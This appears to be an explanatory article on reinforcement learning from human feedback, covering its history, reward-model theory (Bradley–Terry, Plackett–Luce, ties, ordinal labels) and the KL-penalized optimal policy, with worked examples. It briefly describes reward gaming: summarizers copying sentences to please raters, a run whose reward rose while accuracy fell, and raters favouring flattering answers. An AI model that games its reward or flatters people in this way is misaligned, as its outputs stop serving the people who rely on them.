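# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training language models on people's comparisons of responses

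## What training on human comparisons involves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Usually, people compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the best one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT and ChatGPT this way in 2022. Developers still use the method in late 2026, mostly as one of several training stages.

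Reinforcement learning from human feedback is useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, trying actions and shifting toward those that earn a higher number, called the reward, which someone has to supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its designer would have to compute success from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Text is just as hard to score. Researchers on summarization long relied on ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, although critics had found that it tracks human judgment poorly, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning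 to summarize from human feedback*.

The system can instead learn from demonstrations, but these have their own limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, that the learner struggles to outperform that person, and that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating, since many readers who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better.

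### From predicting text to answering

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To produce a passage, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Most of the model's knowledge and fluency comes from this stage.

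Call the request the prompt, $x$, and the text that the model generates the response, $y$, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, the language model being trained is the policy, and writing a response is its action.

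A good predictor of web text can still be a poor assistant. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of its InstructGPT models, illustrates this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the pretrained model, continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's reply began "People went to the moon". GPT-3's continuation is a sensible guess about a web page, since a page that opens with one such request may well be a list of them, but it is useless as an answer.

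### One prompt through three steps

The InstructGPT procedure became the standard outline of the method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted harmful output. Suppose the moon prompt goes through their process.

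**Imitating examples.** A rater writes a good response to a prompt, such as an explanation for a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that response. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model, but raters had to write others because training needed plain instructions to start from and GPT-3's users seldom typed them.

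Stiennon and colleagues observe that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it pushes the model toward the weak examples in the data as well as the strong ones.

**Fitting a reward model.** The fine-tuned model generates several responses to the moon prompt. One might digress into orbital mechanics, another might get the year wrong, and a third might be short and clear. A rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and since a ranking orders every pair in it, nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The reward model starts as a language model, but its final layer, which produced token probabilities, is replaced with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability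 that a rater prefers one to the other, and training adjusts the reward model so that preferred responses score higher. After training on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, InstructGPT's reward model could score responses that no person had read.

**Training the policy against the reward model.** The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses that score better than expected more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step and no new human judgments. They also penalized the policy for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. The reward model has learned only from responses similar to those the earlier models write, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those. A developer can then collect comparisons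 of the new policy's responses and repeat the second and third steps. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

Researchers use a reward model because human judgments are expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had their policies generate two million responses per training run, but paid for only 5,000 human comparisons on their simplest tasks and 60,000 on summarization. Paying raters to score all two million responses would have exceeded any ordinary research budget.

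This form of reinforcement learning is simpler than the kind used to play games. A game-playing agent acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action before taking the next. Here the policy responds to a prompt, receives one score, and the episode ends. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response normally has no influence on the next prompt, which makes the task a bandit problem. Implementations may treat each token as a separate step, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but the reward model still scores only the finished text.

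### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble scoring responses consistently when the distinctions were fine. Consistent scores out of ten would carry more information than choices between responses, but tests on artificial tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with video clips. Comparisons are probably easier to make consistently because raters don't need a shared scale. A harsh rater and a lenient one may give the same response a four and a seven and still agree that it is better than the alternative. Showing several responses together also lets raters read the prompt only once, which matters when the prompt is a long article.

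According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main weakness of pairwise comparison is that it hides how strong a preference is, so an arbitrary choice between two decent answers is recorded in the same way as the rejection of a dangerous one. People also disagree when they compare responses. When Ziegler and his co-authors chose the best of four texts on tasks they had designed themselves, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

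The choices also depend on who makes them and what instructions they follow. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their raters and researchers, not to "human values" more broadly. Raters had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and the researchers had to decide what should count when goals conflict, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. When they trained their system, the first of its kind to be widely used, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. They left the harder design decision about how to handle such conflicts in training to future work.

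### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Learning from human feedback is older than large language models. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a person watched an agent and rewarded it directly. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour et al. and Cheng et al., with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In this approach, the learner infers its objective from judgments such as "this behavior is better than that one" and needs no numerical reward. The early problems were small. Some had only four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features.

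Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games or simulated robots, and chose the better clip, declared a tie or said they could not compare the two. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices, treating reward as a hidden quantity that explained them. While the agent acted, raters compared clips of its behavior and the reward model was continually updated on their answers. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a reward formula.

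Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. The summarization models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020 with larger models and supervised raters much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. InstructGPT then extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type, and in January 2022 OpenAI made it the default model for developers who used its service.

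ChatGPT followed that November. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT with a slightly different way of collecting data. Trainers wrote both sides of example conversations, then ranked alternative replies in conversations they had held with the chatbot. The name RLHF is also recent. Christiano and colleagues called their 2017 work preference-based reinforcement learning, though many authors now cite it as the founding RLHF paper.

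### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

OpenAI said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers partly because, during reinforcement learning, "there's currently no source of truth." A reward model estimates what raters would prefer, and raters can prefer a confident error. Some tasks do have a source of truth, because a program can run unit tests on code, match the final answer to a math problem against the known one, or check a formal proof. A reward that comes from such a check is called a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes RLHF, which trains a model against a learned judge, from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which trains it against a program.

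The same algorithm can use a learned reward or a programmed one, but each kind of reward fails to measure some things. No unit test can measure whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old. A programmed reward can also favor something other than the goal, as a learned one can. Verma reports a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Most reinforcement learning on language models now uses verifiable rewards. In Lambert's account of the main recipes, Tülu 3 added a small stage of this training in late 2024, on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 made it the center of the process in early 2025. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model commonly applies. InstructGPT's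 fine-tuning took under 2% of the compute used for pretraining, but Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, judges that reinforcement learning of all kinds now takes more compute than pretraining.

Human comparisons have a narrower role in this sequence than they had in 2022. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a typical order. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the model with verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, then on long software-engineering problems, and then with RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a different process for the successor model, in which NVIDIA trains several specialist models and then trains one final model to reproduce their skills. Closed developers publish less, but Anthropic's *System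 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

People now use the term "RLHF" more broadly than its literal meaning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses it for reinforcement learning against any learned reward model. The recipe used an existing reward model and collected no new human judgments. Many pipelines also use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses instead of a human rater.

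### What kinds of evidence there are

If people's choices obey the Bradley–Terry model, a theorem can establish which scores the data determine and which policy is best under a given penalty. Testing whether people choose that way requires experiments.

The best evidence that the method improves what raters see comes from experiments in which researchers train models with and without it and ask people which responses are better. However, Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it, because success may show only that the model has fitted their habits. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in a second group of raters who had produced no training data. This guards against the quirks of individuals, but not against errors that most people share.

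Simulations avoid this problem by replacing the rater with a known formula. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their tests with an artificial rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of positive and negative reviews. Researchers who know the true reward can measure exactly how far a policy falls short of it. But an artificial rater makes only the mistakes its designer builds in, while real raters get tired, skim and prefer responses that tell them they are right.

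Analyses of existing comparison data can show which features of a response, such as length or a confident tone, are correlated with being chosen, but they cannot establish by themselves what a model will do after training on the data. Experiments on raters give better evidence about causes, since a researcher can change one feature of a response and see whether the rater's choice changes, but they also don't show how the trained model will behave. Deployed systems have real users and consequences, but their developers change many parts of training between releases and disclose only some of the changes. This makes it hard to trace a released model's good or bad habits back to the comparisons.

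## Theory: turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns raters' choices into scores, dates from 1952, when two statisticians published it for analyzing paired comparisons.

### From hidden scores to choices

Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$. A rater comparing two responses perceives each one's score plus random noise, $\varepsilon$, and picks the response that seems better. The noise stands for anything that could make the same person choose differently on another day, such as skimming a paragraph. Economists call this a random utility model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that researchers first used such models to study how people tell similar sensations apart and how they choose a means of transport.

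Write $\Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$ for the gap between two scores. The rater picks $y_1$ when $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + \Delta$, and the probability of that depends on how the noise is distributed. The usual assumption is independent noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $t$, then $y_1$ wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging this over all values of $t$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $u = e^{-t}$ gives

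$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. The Gumbel assumption is largely a convenience, because normally distributed noise would give a very similar curve but without such a simple formula.

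The same equation can be written as $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, where each response has a strength $e^r$ and wins with probability proportional to it. A gap of 1 between the scores therefore means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88%. According to *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), the psychologist Duncan Luce derived this formula in 1959 from an axiom about how people choose among items, without assuming any noise.

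This is a demanding assumption. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not fit this pattern, and some sets of preferences are even circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that developers normally fit the model by assuming it holds, and they work out when it is appropriate.

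Christiano and colleagues call the hidden score a "latent factor" and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. On the Elo scale, a reward gap of 1 is about 174 points. For their video clips, they added up the predicted reward at each moment and compared the totals. As a latent factor, the score is the quantity that best accounts for the raters' choices, even if no rater has a number in mind. Anything that consistently sways raters therefore becomes part of the score, whether or not it makes the response better.

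### The loss and one training step

Call the response that the rater picked $y_w$ and the other one $y_l$. The reward model $r_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

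The loss is small when the model gives the actual choice a high probability and grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. The last column of the table shows the size of the loss's slope, $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart.

| Score gap, picked minus rejected | Predicted chance of the pick | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
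| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Suppose the reward model scores a short, clear explanation of the moon landing at 1 and a digression into orbital mechanics at 0, and the rater picks the clear one. The model gave this choice a probability of 73%, so the correction is small. If the scores could move freely, the training step would raise the clear response's score and lower the digression's, each by 0.27 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, they would become 1.027 and −0.027, and the predicted preference for the clear response would rise from 73.1% to 74.2%. Had the rater picked the digression, the scores would have moved the other way, almost three times as far. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which are used to score every response. Other clear explanations for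 children therefore probably gain a little too, and this is how the model comes to score responses that no rater has seen.

The size of the gap depends on how much raters disagree. If 73% of raters pick A and 27% pick B, the pushes balance at a gap of 1, because 73 pushes of 0.27 cancel 27 pushes of 0.73. If every rater picks A, the pushes never balance, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Most pairs in a real dataset get only one judgment, so the model has to learn the size of a gap from how consistently raters judge similar pairs. Too much training on the same comparisons inflates the gaps. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook.

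The formula also implies that raters almost never get an easy comparison wrong. At a gap of 5, it leaves less than a 1% chance of the worse response winning. Christiano and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since people slip at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. They assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

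The prediction now stays between 5% and 95%. When a rater chooses a response scored 10 points lower than the other, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and changes the scores by nearly the maximum amount. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and the scores hardly change. The drawback is that the model also learns very little when the rater was right and the scores were badly wrong.

### What comparisons cannot fix

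Since the loss contains only differences between scores, it cannot determine their level. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x, y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences between them nor the loss. A reward model could score two explanations of the moon landing at 5 and 4 and two sonnets at −2 and −3, or the explanations at −2 and −3 and the sonnets at 5 and 4, and fit the comparisons within each pair equally well. Those comparisons don't establish that the explanations are better than the sonnets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device."

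This does not affect choosing the best of several responses to one prompt. But a developer who wants to keep the best 30% of a large collection of prompts and responses has to compare scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) tested how well reward models do this on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six published reward models picked sets with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, while random selection would give 2.83. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This did not change how responses to the same prompt ranked against each other, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

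So the level of the scores carried useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairs, where the loss does not determine it. A likely reason is that the same weights score every prompt, so an evasive response tends to score low on any prompt. But a developer can't rely on this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models themselves, adding each prompt's average rating as a target improved selection across prompts by about 0.12 points for the larger model. The version without the target was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%, so a developer who compared the two on that accuracy would have chosen the worse one for selecting across prompts.

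Comparing responses to different prompts would also help put scores for those prompts on a common scale. Pukdee and colleagues identify connectivity in the comparison data as one factor that affects how many comparisons training needs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict raters to one prompt at a time. If scores are normally distributed around a different average for each prompt, responses to different prompts also tend to have scores that are further apart, which makes them easier to judge. But raters would have to make less familiar judgments, such as whether an explanation of the moon landing answers its prompt better than a sonnet answers another.

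Because the level is arbitrary, developers set it by convention before reinforcement learning begins. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their reward model's scores by one constant so that the raters' own example responses averaged zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than a typical human-written example". Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. They also averaged the predictions of several reward models, normalizing each model's predictions first because the models could have settled at different levels. A single shift for the whole model gives the policy's training a sensible starting point, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. That would require a reference response with a known score for each prompt, which Zeng and colleagues give as the condition for a unique solution.

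### Building the reward model

The layer that gives a reward model its single output is called a scalar head. As the network reads a prompt and response, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state, which summarizes the text up to that point. The scalar head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y) + b$$

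Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant that cancels when the loss subtracts one score from another. Reward models usually take $h$ from the last token because, in a network that processes text from left to right, only that token's hidden state can depend on the whole response.

If $h$ were fixed, fitting the head would reduce to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. In the largest GPT-3 model, each hidden state contains 12,288 numbers. In practice, developers train the entire network together with the head, so the hidden states also adapt to the comparisons. Starting from a pretrained model matters because a few tens of thousands of comparisons are too few to train a network to process language from scratch.

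The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. This used much less compute, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

### Rankings of more than two responses

The simplest way to use a ranking is to split it into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. Ouyang and colleagues initially shuffled all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. With nine responses to a prompt, each one appears in eight pairs, so one pass already means eight updates on the same text. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. For $K$ responses, the loss for one prompt is

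$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The division stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training. The network also has to read each response only once, since the same nine scores serve all 36 comparisons.

The Plackett–Luce model handles the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the rater chooses the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

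$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}$$

If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring one ranks first with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of ranking all three in order of score is 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. It also follows from the same assumption about noise, since ranking responses by score plus Gumbel noise produces each order with the probability the formula gives.

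Splitting a ranking into pairs is slightly wrong by comparison, because it treats the pairs as independent judgments. For the three scores above, independent judgments would form a cycle about 13% of the time, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which is impossible in a ranking. Lambert mentions that Starling, an early open model, used the Plackett–Luce loss.

### Ties and degrees of preference

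The basic model doesn't allow for ties. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a choice for each clip, which pulls the two scores closer together, and dropped pairs that the rater couldn't compare. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same shortcut in chatbot rankings, where a tie has been counted as half a win.

Statisticians developed fuller models decades ago. Rao and Kupper's version from 1967 assumes that the rater declares a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, $\log\theta$:

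$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta)$$

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of the two possible wins. With $\theta = 2$, equally good responses tie a third of the time, and responses whose scores differ by 2 tie 15% of the time. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson's model satisfies Luce's axiom, unlike Rao and Kupper's. When the scores differ by 2, Davidson's model keeps the odds of a win against a loss at 7.4 to 1, while Rao and Kupper's threshold raises them to about 12 to 1.

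Many datasets force raters to pick a winner even when they see no difference. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved that if raters follow the threshold model and pick at random in those cases, the learned gaps are smaller than the true ones, because random picks make preferences look weaker. With $\theta = 2$, the effect is small, and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.83. With $\theta = 5$, where equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, a true gap of 1 falls to 0.58. Modeling ties improved results in their experiments, but language models had labeled those ties because the researchers lacked suitable human data.

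Some datasets record how much better one response is than the other. The public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from −3, "significantly worse", to +3, "significantly better". For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin based on such labels from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap. Developers had to choose the margins by hand, and Lambert reports that Meta dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Other developers multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference or replaced the label with a probability such as 0.85.

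Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of these adjustments comes from a model of how people assign the labels. They use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the possible score gaps into bands, and the rater perceives the gap with some noise and reports the band it seems to fall in. If a band's upper threshold is $\zeta$, the chance that the rater reports that band or a lower one is $\sigma(\zeta - \Delta)$. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero, a true gap of 1 would produce "about equal" 20% of the time, the three degrees of "better" 24%, 26% and 12% of the time, and some degree of "worse" the remaining 18%. Training fits the thresholds along with the scores. With just one threshold on each side, this is Rao and Kupper's model of ties, a connection that *Interpretable Feature Discovery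 from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also draws.

On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older adjustments, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The gains in picking the better response were less consistent. Afsharrad and colleagues tried three base models on two datasets, and their preferred version had the best average on a standard benchmark in three of the six cases. They also had to penalize large thresholds, because a model that orders every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together.

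A rater's response time may indicate the strength of a preference, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Some raters are faster overall, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as the judgments of a single rater. It trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps in reward between the two responses. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times may be less informative.

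The strength of a preference matters because reinforcement learning maximizes an average score. Suppose one policy usually writes a slightly better response than another but occasionally writes a terrible one. Which policy has the higher average depends on the sizes of the gaps between the responses, even if their order is clear.

### Reward models with more than one output

Some reward models have several heads that each score one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. ArmoRM, URM and DPA, three of the models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, work this way. They are trained on ratings of individual responses, and each head learns to match the ratings for its attribute. Unlike comparisons, ratings determine the level of the scores, because adding a constant to every score would move the predictions away from the ratings. The weakness is that raters use scales differently.

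The policy still needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the attributes, for example as a weighted sum. The weights can change without retraining the reward model, and anyone can see how much verbosity counts. With a scalar model, the comparisons determine these weights implicitly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this causes mistakes on individual prompts. If most winning responses in the data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

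A generative reward model writes out a judgment before giving its verdict. It keeps the language model's ordinary final layer and produces text, so it can check a calculation or compare two responses. *RightDiff* (2026) describes one that lists the differences between the responses, writes criteria for that pair, applies each criterion and names the winner. A larger language model wrote example judgments to train it. The developers discarded any example that contradicted the preference recorded in the dataset or quoted words that weren't in the responses. They used 50,000 of the remaining examples for supervised fine-tuning, then did reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

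Developers can inspect the written judgment, but generating it makes every score slower and more expensive. A generative model that needs two responses as input is awkward for choosing among many, since 16 responses form 120 pairs. A model that rates each response individually avoids this problem but gives coarse scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two Claude models for a rating from 0 to 4 and averaged ten answers, 27% of the pairs they needed to rank were still tied with one model and 36% with the other.

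*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a design between scalar and generative reward models. The model keeps its ordinary final layer, but the developers read off the probability it assigns to each possible rating instead of having it write a judgment. They train it so that a rating drawn for the preferred response is likely to be higher than one drawn for the other. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the distribution around each score always has the same Gumbel shape. Learning the shape allows the model to distinguish a response that half the raters would give a 6 and half an 8 from one that everyone would give a 7.

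## Theory: training the language model against the scores

A policy that simply maximized the reward model's score would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

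The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. For each response, it compares the probabilities that the two models assign:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. Developers estimate it from the responses they sample. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token adds log 2, or 0.69, to the response's total. Subtracting β times the total from the reward model's score gives a penalized reward:

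$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy's responses varied. There are many good sonnets, and a policy that always wrote the same one would miss the others and stop improving, because it learns only from the responses it samples. Second, it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. Training too hard against those scores eventually makes the responses worse.

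### The optimal policy

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the score $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so both parts of the objective fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

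$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

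Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each reference probability by its multiplier gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that sum gives the probabilities below.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
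|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Always choosing C would earn an average reward of 2, but the KL divergence from the reference model would be log 5, or 1.61. At β = 1 the objective would then be 0.39, which is worse than the unchanged reference model (0.70) and much worse than the optimum (1.03). At the optimum, all three responses have the same penalized reward, 1.03. C has the highest score but also the largest penalty, while A has become less likely than before, so its penalty is negative and adds to its score.

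Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same amount, so the arbitrary level of the reward model's scores doesn't affect the optimum. The size of the gaps between scores does affect it, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that works with one reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong with another. Overtraining a reward model inflates the gaps, which weakens the penalty.

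The formula also shows how hard it is to make a rare response common. If the reference model writes one response a million times less often than another, the rare one's score must be 1.4 points higher for the two to become equally likely at β = 0.1, and 13.8 points higher at β = 1. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its score.

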